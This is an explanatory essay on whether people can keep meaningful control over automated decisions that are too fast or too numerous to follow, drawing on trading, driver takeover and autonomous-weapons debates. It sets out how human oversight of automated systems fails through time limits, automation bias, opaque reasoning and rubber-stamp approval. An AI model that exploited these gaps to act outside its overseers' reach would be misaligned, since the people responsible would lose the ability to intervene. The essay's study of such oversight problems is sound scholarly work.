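# Human agency and meaningful control over decisions made faster than people can follow

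## How decisions come to be made faster than people can follow

Computers now make many decisions that people used to make, such as whether to buy a share, which post to show a reader, when to brake a car, and which buildings to add to a list of targets. Some of these decisions are made before a person could notice that anything has happened, and others are so numerous that nobody could look at more than a sample. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about what it could mean for people to be in charge under these conditions. Many governments have welcomed the idea that people must keep control of automated weapons, but they have not yet agreed on what that control consists of.

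Agency is the capacity to act for reasons and to bring about what one intends. Authority is the recognised right to make and revise decisions on behalf of others. A person can have one without the other. For example, an officer may have the authority to reject a target but no time to find a reason to do so.

*Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 brought it into use from 2013. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can take part in an attack while having very little control over it, for example by pressing a "fire" button whenever a computer shows a signal, without understanding what the signal stands for. Control is meaningful when it is good enough for people to direct an automated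 system and to answer for what it does. Writers disagree about what this requires. Some require a person who can step in at the time, while others ask that the system respond to human reasons and that somebody in the chain of design and use can answer for the result. Among the things that make control difficult, Abbink and colleagues put speed first, ahead of the opacity of the software and the complexity of the organisations around it.

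### From a quarter of a second to a few millionths

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65 press a button each time a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They pressed it an average of 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) after the target appeared, or 213 after subtracting the delays in the monitor and the mouse. Using a separate finger-tapping test, the researchers estimated that detection alone took about 131 milliseconds and that movement accounted for the rest. Other large studies give averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, a spread that Woods and colleagues attribute partly to slow equipment. A quarter of a second is a fair round figure for a simple reaction, but it understates the time a decision takes, because the volunteers knew what was coming and had only one button to press.

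Harder mental tasks take people longer. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier work finding that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to see that her king is in checkmate, and that a typical motorist needs about a second to decide and act. Weighing reasons takes much longer. The cognitive scientist Allen Newell sorted human action into bands, each ten times longer than the one below, and MacKenzie (2026) reproduces his scale in *Looking Back to the Future*. A single deliberate act takes about a tenth of a second, a simple operation about one second, rational tasks minutes to hours, and social processes days to months. These are orders of magnitude rather than measurements, but they roughly match experience: considered judgment takes a practised person seconds on a familiar question and a committee days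 on a new one.

Financial markets are at the other end of the scale. High-frequency trading is automated trading in which firms place and withdraw orders within thousandths or millionths of a second. SEC (2014), a literature review by staff of the American securities regulator, notes that the commission had found the term "not clearly defined" and had instead listed characteristics often attributed to it. The FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, a glossary entry from the British financial regulator, repeats the firmer definition in European law. That legal definition has three parts: equipment that minimises delay, such as a server inside the exchange's building; a high rate of messages during the day; and a system that starts, generates, routes or executes orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders".

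*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) puts the decision time of high-frequency trading systems at a few microseconds (millionths of a second), and the time for an order to reach the exchange and appear on the public feed at about 29 microseconds. *Exstill* (2026) cites a record of 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between the last bit of market data that a decision needs and the first bit of the resulting order, on a circuit that the firm can wire for that one job. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that traders commonly measured the speed race in milliseconds a decade earlier. The 5 to 10 microseconds often quoted from that paper is the margin by which the winner of a typical race beats the first loser, not the time a system takes to decide.

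An automated trading decision takes about ten microseconds, on a generous estimate. A person's button press takes about a quarter of a second, which is 25,000 times as long. If the trading decision took one second, the button press would take nearly seven hours on the same scale, and ten minutes' thought would take almost two years.

Artificial intelligence is not always this fast. *Exstill* reports a simulated trading test in which a mid-sized language model took between 0.71 and 1.30 seconds per decision, about as long as the motorist. The fastest trading doesn't use language models. Supervisors lose track of a language model's decisions for a different reason.

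### Too fast, too many, too late

A language model that takes one second over each decision and never stops makes 3,600 decisions an hour. A person could judge any one of them, but if each review took a minute, it would take 60 people to keep up with one copy of the model. Abbink and colleagues see the same difficulty in recommender systems, the software that picks what people watch and read, which can work too fast and use too much data for anyone to monitor.

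Decisions can be too numerous for people to follow. A single decision can also be made too fast, as with the trading order, where a thousand extra reviewers would make no difference. Even when a single decision is made slowly, events can leave people too little time to think, whether or not a computer is involved. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) gives the example of nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and in that time a government must detect the launch, judge whether it is real and decide what to do.

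Amoroso and colleagues call the missile case inherent scarcity, because the situation itself limits the time available. They contrast it with induced scarcity, where an organisation sets a pace to match its machines, as in the Israeli army's alleged use of target-listing software in Gaza. The allegations come from the magazines +972 and Local Call, which relied on anonymous sources in the army. One source said that automation had raised the output of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Another reported normally spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, enough to check that the person was male. A source also said that superiors judged reviewers by the number of targets they produced. If the accounts are right, the army itself created much of the time pressure. In that case, the list did not impose a deadline as a missile in flight does, and a commander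 could have given reviewers ten minutes per target by accepting fewer targets.

Whether a scarcity of time is inherent or induced depends a good deal on whose decision is being considered and what they have the power to change. A trading firm that pauses to think loses to a rival that does not, so for the firm the scarcity is as real as it is for someone facing an incoming missile. Yet Aquilina and colleagues point out that the reward for being first exists because exchanges process orders one at a time and in continuous time. An exchange could process them differently, so it has chosen a condition that the firm has to accept. Armies are in a similar position towards each other, since each has reason to fear that an enemy will decide faster.

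### Wiener's argument

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had worked out most of the difficulty before any of these systems existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, so people can always step in and change its course. He allowed that people can perhaps eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they build, but his argument depends on how long that understanding takes.

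Machines already act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so a machine may finish a task before anyone understands how it was doing it. This matters even if the machine is no more intelligent than people. People can still criticise the machine, but Wiener warned that "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He gave the example of programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics those people had not foreseen. Understanding therefore has to develop in step with performance, or it comes too late to prevent harm. Wiener compared the problem to driving a car that may run head-on into a wall before the driver has taken in what the senses report and stopped.

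The argument so far is about slowness, but Wiener added a second requirement that is easier to overlook. People steer by feedback: they act, observe the effect and adjust. To prevent a disaster, they must be able to change the machine's course and also know when to do it. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An off switch lets an operator stop the machine, but it doesn't help if the operator cannot tell when to use it.

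Two of Wiener's illustrations show how general he meant this to be. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. He knows something is wrong, but he might drown before he could find the counter-spell in his master's library. In the second, the owner of a bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles, because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. The factory does not run at the speed of trading, but it still produces bottles faster than the owner learns that they won't sell. Wiener concluded that this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is quicker.

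Wiener thought that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people cannot get the data to intervene, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. His advice shifts the work from approving, correcting or stopping the system while it acts (contemporaneous control) to fixing beforehand what it may do, where, when and within what limits (advance control).

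Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the checkers program, answered Wiener in the same journal four months later. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, Samuel denied that a machine is a genie or has a will. He said that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer laid down. This is a serious reply to Wiener's argument about originality, but it hardly addresses his argument about time. Even if the bottle factory follows its owner's instructions exactly, he still learns what he needed to know six months too late.

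### The intervention window

Wiener gave no formula, but his two requirements fit into a simple one. The intervention window is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the moment when the outcome can no longer be changed. A person can change the outcome only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window.

This model is an aid to explanation, not an established law. Real people run the steps together, and a practised driver may brake before she could say why. The model is useful because it shows which steps take up the time. Wiener's ataxia lengthens the first step, perhaps without limit, and the apprentice in the library runs out of time on the last.

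Abbink and colleagues use the example of a driver who must take over a partly automated car when the automation meets something it cannot handle. Suppose the car is travelling at 72 kilometres an hour, or 20 metres a second, and the software fails to register a lorry stopped in its lane. The lorry comes into view 60 metres ahead. If hard braking slows the car by 8 metres a second every second, the car needs 25 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration, or 400 ÷ 16). To avoid a collision, the driver must therefore start braking at least 25 metres before the lorry. The car reaches that point after travelling 35 metres, which takes 1.75 seconds.

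An attentive driver who reacts in one second, the time Johnson and colleagues give for a typical motorist, travels 20 metres before braking and stops 15 metres short of the lorry. If she is reading a message, as people will when a car drives itself, she may need an extra second to look up and another half-second to grasp that the car is not going to brake. She then starts braking after 2.5 seconds, with only 10 metres left, and hits the lorry at about 56 kilometres an hour.

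If the attentive driver goes half again as fast, at 108 kilometres an hour, the stopping distance grows to a little over 56 metres and the window shrinks from 1.75 seconds to an eighth of a second, a fourteenth of what it was. That is slightly less than the 131 milliseconds that Woods and colleagues estimated people need just to detect a target they are waiting for, so no amount of attention or training will let a driver react in time.

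The example also shows that the window for intervening depends on the outcome in question. The driver with the message was too late to avoid the collision but still in time to reduce the impact speed from 72 kilometres an hour to 56. Anyone who claims that people can no longer intervene in a process should say which outcome people can no longer change.

By the same sum, a faster machine does not always give its users more time. Some proponents of artificial intelligence in nuclear early warning hope that it will recognise a launch sooner and leave leaders longer to think, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. A detector with an excellent average record may still, on rare occasions, report missiles that do not exist. Because one such report could set off a nuclear strike, somebody has to check it, and the opacity of the software slows the check. If the detector saves two minutes and the check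 takes three, the leaders have less time than before. These figures are hypothetical, and Amoroso and colleagues give no measurements; they argue from known weaknesses of machine learning in other fields. Still, anyone who promises that faster detection will save time has to show that the time saved is not lost again in working out whether the report is right.

### Where the person stands, and why anyone wants her there

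Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's role in an automated system in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can override actions under way, and a person off the loop can do neither once the system is running.

The labels are useful only once we specify what counts as an action. A trader who can switch off a high-frequency program is off the loop for any single order, which is over before she could see it, but on the loop for the day's trading, which she can end. Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee control. The reviewers in the Gaza reports were formally in the loop, since each bombing needed their approval. If they had 20 seconds to decide and a quota to meet, they lost most of their agency even though they kept their authority.

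How much it matters that people lose the chance to intervene depends on why they wanted control. The most familiar reason is safety, since a person may catch the machine's mistakes. It is also the most conditional, because it no longer applies if the machine does better alone. Another reason is to have somebody answer for harm, and for that, clearly assigning responsibility beforehand may matter more than having a person present at the time. Some people object, on moral grounds or for the sake of dignity, to letting a machine decide certain questions at all, above all whether to kill, however accurate it is. Others want the people subject to a decision to understand it well enough to consent to it or contest it. An institution may also keep a person visibly in charge to keep the public's trust, even where that person does nothing to improve the result.

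Human control can still serve one of these purposes when it can no longer serve another. Nobody can make a ten-microsecond trade safer by watching it, but a regulator can decide beforehand which firm and which manager will be accountable for it. If a computer estimates that a prisoner will reoffend, he can still challenge the estimate weeks later, and the speed of the calculation makes no difference to him. But neither limits set in advance nor an inquiry afterwards will satisfy those who object to killing by machine because they believe a human must make the final decision before a death.

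## The view that control needs a person who can judge and stop the action in time

People who believe that a human must make the final decision before a death hold that someone must consider the attack itself while there is still time to call it off. This is the strictest form of contemporaneous control, and its defenders have developed it most fully for weapons.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who had helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, made an early and influential case for this view. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argued that nobody may hand the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process. He began from the laws of war, which require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. In his view, these rules take judgement to apply,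 unlike the rules of chess. For example, a civilian loses protection against attack while taking a direct part in the fighting. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives three tests for direct participation: the act must be likely to do enough harm, must cause it directly, and must aim to help one side against the other. Whether a man carrying a crate towards a roadblock meets these tests depends on what is in the crate, who it is for and what he is trying to do.

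Asaro argues that a soldier should keep the decision even if software could one day apply such tests more accurately than a frightened soldier. He takes due process to be a right to question whether a rule fits the case, and to put that question to a person who can understand it. On his view, a more accurate program should therefore advise the soldier, not replace him. This is a good argument when the soldier has time to take advice.

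Asaro argues that whoever authorises force must do more than be present. They must have "sufficient time to be deliberative", be trained and well informed, and be accountable. He thinks a badly trained person who presses a button as targets stream down a screen may be no better than an automaton. We usually blame people less for decisions they had to make in a hurry, so Asaro faults designers who force haste on operators, because they have built systems in which nobody is fully responsible. He also rejects the argument that a standard is too high because hurried people fail to meet it. If the accounts from Gaza are right, reviewers there normally spent 20 seconds on a target, which falls well short of his standard.

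Asaro's principle implies that armies should not use a weapon when nobody can deliberate in the time available, so the view does not assume that people can keep up with fast weapons. Asaro was openly arguing for a ban by treaty, though some critics call demands of this kind a ban in disguise.

### Control over each attack

Campaigners gave diplomats a shorter formula. In *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016), the campaign group Article 36 urged the British government to back meaningful human control "over every individual attack". Several states took up the same wording. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* lists Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as strong supporters of control over individual attacks at one international meeting.

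In the law of war, an "attack" is smaller than a military operation or a strategy, so a general does not control the attacks within a campaign just by approving the campaign. But one attack may include many shots at many objects, so Article 36's demand for control over attacks is in that respect looser than Asaro's, which applies to each use of force against a human life.

Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 spelled out what the control would take in a briefing paper for the UN talks of April 2016. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list four elements:

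- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The elements of control depend on one another. A weapon that behaves predictably on a test range may still surprise a commander who knows little about the town where she uses it. Accountability also depends on timing, because it falls on people who were able to act or intervene, including those who could have stopped an attack but did not.

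Roff and Moyes require a person to start the weapon while the information she is acting on is still relevant. They also require some means of interrupting it afterwards. But they say "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to days, and that when a system is too fast for people, "either another system, process, or human" may intervene.

That is a large concession. No person can intervene within a picosecond, so at such speeds one machine has to check another, using rules that people wrote beforehand. Roff and Moyes keep a human at the start of the attack and hold humans to account at the end, but they allow the attack to run without one in between. Asaro could perhaps accept this for an attack on an empty vehicle, but hardly for an attack on people. Roff and Moyes offer their elements as working tools and leave how much of each is enough to be settled politically.

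### Schwarz's three limits

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that people can meet even this more flexible standard. She sketched her argument in a post on an ICRC blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, and developed it in a longer article, *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. In the article, she disputes the assumption that a weapon is a tool whose user stays in charge. When software finds targets and puts a short list on a screen, it shapes what the user attends to before the user decides anything. Schwarz gives three separate reasons why the user's control fails.

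One obstacle is cognitive. Drawing on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Schwarz distinguishes deliberate reasoning from the automatic kind people use for everyday tasks. Automatic reasoning is quick because it ignores doubt and missing evidence and fits fragments of information into a familiar story. People tend to rely on it when they work with computers, which leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it. Training could help, but frequent software updates may change the system after an operator has learned how it behaves.

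Another is epistemic, meaning it concerns what the operator can know. A machine-learning system finds statistical patterns in data, which may not be the patterns a person would expect. Schwarz cites a network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the background, because the wolves in its training pictures tended to stand on snow and the dogs on grass. She also compares a program with a human commander. An operator who receives a doubtful order from a commander knows something about the commander's training, preferences and prejudices, and so has some idea when to challenge it. The operator rarely knows as much about the data behind a program's recommendation.

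The remaining limit is time. Phalanx and SeaRAM, two American systems that defend ships against missiles, finish their work within a few seconds. Schwarz adds that systems built to predict and recommend also create urgency, because they present the operator with an action and so push her towards taking it.

If a targeting program gave its operator an hour to review each recommendation, the operator would no longer be short of time but might still feel a sense of urgency, which depends on how the software presents its output and on what the army rewards. The cognitive limit would ease but not disappear. Schwarz reports that automation bias is especially marked when time is short, but people also show it when their whole job is to review a machine's decisions, and giving them an hour doesn't ensure that they will use it to deliberate.

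More time would leave the epistemic limit almost unchanged. It helps an operator who has evidence of her own, because she can look at the photograph and see that the animal is a dog. It helps much less if the program has inferred a man's role from correlations in phone records that she cannot interpret. Schwarz's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices that took years to explain. A rule that guarantees reviewers more time would therefore answer only part of Schwarz's case.

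Schwarz draws on general psychology, image recognition and the published aims of military programmes, not on tests of people operating these weapons. Her article therefore gives stronger grounds for doubting that people can meaningfully control them than for ruling it out, and she concludes only that she is "doubtful". She still thinks meaningful human control is a useful legal concept because it holds states to some minimum of human involvement, but she warns against assuming that a soldier who meets the legal standard has acted as a moral agent.

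### Different control for different weapons

If the same standard is too strict for one weapon and too weak for another, the standard could vary by weapon. Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, propose this in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020). They start from the person's three roles. The person has to catch failures before they kill civilians (the "fail-safe actor"), be someone a court can hold responsible for a crime (the "accountability attractor"), and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives (the "moral agency enactor").

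A person can serve as a fail-safe even if she makes more mistakes than the machine overall, because people and machines fail in different ways. Researchers who set out to fool image-recognition systems have made them mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that hardly any person would make. A person can catch some of a machine's mistakes, but only if she has time to look.

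Amoroso and Tamburrini then reject three policies that would treat all weapons alike. "Boxed autonomy" lets a weapon choose its own targets within an area, a period and a target type that a commander fixes in advance. Their counterexample is the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. Civilians may enter the area in that time. "Denied autonomy" forbids machines to select and attack targets, which would rule out missile defences that few people object to. "Supervised autonomy" lets a person veto attacks that the machine begins, but the veto becomes a formality as weapons get faster, and automation bias is worse when people can only override decisions that a machine has already made.

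In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) use five levels of control, adapted from Sharkey, rather than a single policy. They set out where each level would be acceptable.

| Level | Program's part | Person's part | Where the 2021 model allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in choosing or attacking targets | Chooses the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
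| 2 | Offers a choice of targets | Decides which to attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| 3 | Picks the targets | Approves them before the attack | By agreed exception, such as targets that planners have already chosen, or a desert or open sea without civilians |
| 4 | Picks and attacks targets | Watches, and can override or abort | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects |
| 5 | Picks and attacks targets under goals set earlier | Nothing further after activation | Nowhere, unless limits of time and space are so tight that the choice of target is still clearly a person's |

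They call the rules that connect weapons to levels of control "bridge rules". Each rule has an "if" part, which describes the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works, and a "then" part, which sets the level. For instance, if a system only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently orderly setting, then a person must supervise it and be able to override its choices. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or act in a swarm counts in favour of stricter control. States would have to agree on each exception, and any weapon without an agreed exception would stay at level 1 or 2.

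The British air force's change to its Brimstone missile suggests that armed forces sometimes want this kind of control for their own reasons. An early version had to search for targets by itself after launch. That conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

### A missile that arrives in 20 seconds

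Close-in defences are the hardest case for anyone who wants a person to approve each use of force. Phalanx on American ships, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS all shoot at incoming missiles or shells. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second and a ship's radar detects it 6 kilometres away. It will arrive in 20 seconds. If the gun needs the last five seconds to hit it, the crew have 15 seconds to approve the shot. If four missiles arrive together, the crew have less than four seconds for each, and taking longer to check one may let another hit the ship.

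Amoroso and Tamburrini's model passes this test, because it permits level 4 for such defences. In their 2020 article, they cite reasons why these systems trouble few people: the systems repeat a small set of actions in predictable settings with little danger to civilians, and people watch them constantly and can shut them down. On this reasoning, the exception depends partly on what a weapon shoots at, not on the short time available. An equally fast weapon for hunting soldiers could never operate at level 4. Even in an empty desert, a person would have to approve each target before the attack. Asaro had already suggested that a treaty might make a similar exception for borderline cases such as anti-ballistic missile defences. His principle concerns decisions to take human lives, whereas these defences shoot at missiles.

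The exception still weakens the view somewhat. A supervisor with a few seconds and several missiles on her screen cannot judge each shot. She can notice that the system is misbehaving and switch it off, which is useful, but before the missiles appeared, people had already made the judgments that make the arrangement acceptable. They decided that the system would fire only at objects, that civilian aircraft were unlikely to come near and that the ship was in enough danger to switch it on. If they were wrong about the aircraft, a veto gives little protection, because the supervisor has only four seconds to notice the mistake. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that their rules tie the pace of attack to human reaction times except in some defensive uses, where they rely mainly on control exercised in advance.

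Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher who advises on military ethics, draws a wider conclusion from similar cases. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) argues that whether a ship's defences work better with a person approving each shot is a question of fact. If they work worse, safety cannot be the reason for keeping that person there. This is right about safety, but it doesn't address the other reasons for control, which matter most to Asaro when the target is a human being.

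### How governments word the demand

Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly in a group of experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The group's guiding principles require humans to remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but do not specify whether a person must approve each attack.

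The American wording is deliberately flexible. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons, required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, the policy accepted supervised systems for defending crewed ships and bases against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise, provided the systems did not select people as targets. This is very close to their own exception for level 4. However, senior officials could set the policy aside, so a weapon that failed a review one year might pass the next. The department has since revised the directive.

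In May 2021 the ICRC, whose views carry weight because of its role in the law of war, called for new binding rules. These would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and permit others under constraints that include human supervision and the power to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this leaves too much permitted by default. For example, the ICRC's proposal would let an army use a group of predictable drones to hunt for uncrewed radar trucks, with a supervisor and suitable limits, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose each truck until states agreed otherwise.

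By 2025 negotiators in the UN talks were working with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". It combines "judgment", which the Americans prefer, with the campaigners' term "control", and "context-appropriate" allows the requirements for a missile defence to differ from those for an infantry drone. The phrase does not settle who decides what a context requires, a question Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted a treaty to answer case by case. The convention's next review conference is due in November 2026.

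### When the person who approves does not judge

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let its Claude language models be part of fully autonomous weapons, and a dispute with the US defence department escalated. Rosa Villar, who researches international law at the University of Aberdeen, thinks such a refusal may be ethically valuable but draws the line in a misleading place. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that it seems to make human authorisation the central safeguard, although the person who authorises an attack may not exercise any judgment about it.

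Villar is concerned with decision-support systems, which recommend targets and leave the attack to people. An operator can interpret satellite images or intercepted signals herself if a program only displays them, but a program that combines them into a finished target profile has already done the interpretation, by correlating features that may be legally irrelevant. Whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities depends on what he is doing at the time, which the profile may not show. The operator can then approve the attack without making the assessment the law requires of her.

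This is a sound objection to treating approval as proof of control. It is less convincing as an account of Anthropic's position, because a company can refuse one use of its product without believing that every other use is safe. Villar also overstates her case when she treats a recommended profile as preventing a proper assessment. A reviewer who can open the underlying images, ask for more and spend an afternoon on them may still judge for herself. Whether she does depends on the system's design, her workload and her orders.

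Davidovic identifies a problem that would remain even then. Developers test a targeting system together with its operators, and when the operators wrongly distrust it, the developers change the display or the training. For example, testers might keep rejecting correct identifications whenever something resembling a school bus appears beside the target. The developers remove the distracting detail, the testers accept more of the identifications, and accuracy rises. Each change is sensible, but together they teach operators to accept the program's output. A person adds safety as a fail-safe only if she sometimes disagrees with the machine when it is wrong. Developers who train her to agree may remove disagreements that would have saved someone, along with those that were mistakes.

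Davidovic also questions whether a person needs to confirm each target. She sees no moral difference between picking out one enemy fighter and instructing a weapon to attack everyone in an area who meets the same description, if the evidence is equally good. Asaro's principle suggests there might be a difference, because someone looking at a particular man can notice that he has dropped his rocket launcher and raised his hands, while the person who wrote the description can protect him only if they anticipated this.

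## The view that control means responding to human reasons

Suppose the weapon could recognise that the man had dropped his launcher and raised his hands, and held its fire because its designers and commander wanted surrendering fighters spared. Nobody would have judged his case at the time, but he would have lived for the same reason a careful soldier would have spared him. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) treat this link between human reasons and a machine's behaviour as a condition of control. They also require somebody who understands the machine and knows that she may have to answer for it, though she need not be watching when it acts.

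### Guidance control

The theory starts from the older question of how people can be responsible for actions that have causes in their genes, upbringing and circumstances. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control", which means that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own.

A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it lets the person recognise a strong reason to act differently and then act on it. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that recognising and acting are separate abilities. An agoraphobic man who sees someone hurt in the street may know that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. Because he can't act on the reason he recognises, he lacks guidance control.

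The process is the person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do this, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for the effects, and she must have suitable evidence for both beliefs. A victim of brainwashing does not meet these conditions, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can meet them, because she chose to rely on the coin knowing that it was random.

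Neither part requires that the person could have done anything else. Fischer and Ravizza describe a driving-school car with two sets of controls. The learner turns right because she wants to. She guides the car round the corner herself, even though the instructor would have taken over and turned right if she had tried to go left. To test whether her steering responded to reasons, we ask what her own way of deciding would have led her to do if she had had a good reason to go left and the instructor had not intervened. The answer describes the process she actually used, and it can be true even though she couldn't have changed the car's course. Similarly, a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although nothing can break it there.

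People who want someone to be able to stop each attack put great weight on the power that the learner lacks. If guidance control is enough for responsibility, the fact that nobody could have stopped a machine at the last moment doesn't by itself show whether anybody was in control. The learner was steering throughout, whereas the owner of a trading program does nothing while it trades.

### Tracking and tracing

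To cover such cases, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process through which people act, and they adapt both parts of guidance control. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires a system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software lie between a person and the effects.

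They take the word "tracking" from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with a tennis match. A viewer sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal and switches off, sure that Federer has won. Federer has won, but the viewer was watching the previous year's final, which Federer also won and which the BBC was showing because rain had interrupted play. The viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost this year's final, so his belief is true but doesn't track the result.

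For a weapon that checks for children near a target, tracking means that it would detect children if they were there and report none if they weren't, and that its behaviour would change if the relevant people's reasons for attacking changed. The network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background gave correct answers without tracking the animals. Tracking can also depend on who is using an instrument. A fuel gauge that always reads 10 per cent too high tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who don't. The system doesn't have to be infallible or have any general understanding of morality, and people can set a threshold of reliability to suit the purpose.

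Ownership becomes the tracing condition. It must be possible to trace what the system does to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs it or interacts with it. That person must meet two requirements at the same time:

- she understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
- she understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects and the role she occupies.

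The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to respond to reasons at the wheel, but she is responsible for the crash because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this link between one person's earlier choice and what she does later to many people and the machines they build.

The first requirement can demand a lot of knowledge. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, listed what a general should consider before using an autonomous drone. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether civilians may be nearby, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. Kozlovski points out that the theory leaves "understand" vague. It might mean knowing how a system usually behaves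 or having expert knowledge of how it works inside.

The same person must also have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Then nobody satisfies the condition, and there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility.

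### Control without a person at the time

Neither condition requires the human to act at a particular time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject Asaro's demand for a human decision close to each attack, and argue that a person can control an outcome from far away and long before it happens. One of their examples is an airliner's collision-avoidance system, which can swerve the aircraft away from another. Pilots can override the system, but the default policy is to defer to it in a split-second emergency. Much of the pilot's duty comes earlier, when he must check, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he fails to check and later can't avoid a collision, he is responsible because of that earlier failure. The designers must make such a check reasonably easy.

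The same reasoning can apply to a system that works in microseconds. Imagine that a trading firm's risk manager, to protect clients' money, sets up a program that blocks any order too large for the firm to afford. The program takes account of current prices and the firm's holdings, so on a bad day it blocks an order that it would have allowed on a good one. The manager knows which errors it misses and that people will blame her for them. The program could satisfy both conditions even though she never sees an order.

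A person who presses "fire" at every signal without knowing what it stands for would press it whether the target was a tank or a school bus. He does nothing to make the attack respond to reasons, and he cannot be the person the tracing condition requires. Unless someone else in the chain supplies what he lacks, the arrangement fails both conditions even though a human is in the loop.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still thought in 2018 that autonomous weapons could neither follow the reasoning that the law of war requires nor adjust to a disorderly battlefield, so a weapon that started attacks there without supervision would be outside meaningful human control. They accepted that future weapons might be under such control if armies restricted them to suitable operations. They and Asaro therefore disagreed more about the principle than about the weapons of the time.

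### From braking now to getting home safely

If a system must respond to the relevant reasons, someone has to specify which reasons are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, address this question for cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. They rank reasons by how closely those reasons influence what the car does. Simple intentions, such as to brake now or steer right, are at the proximal end of the scale. More distal reasons, such as getting home safely, usually form earlier and explain a whole series of manoeuvres. Laws and social norms are more distal still, so the scale includes the reasons of lawmakers and other people far from the car.

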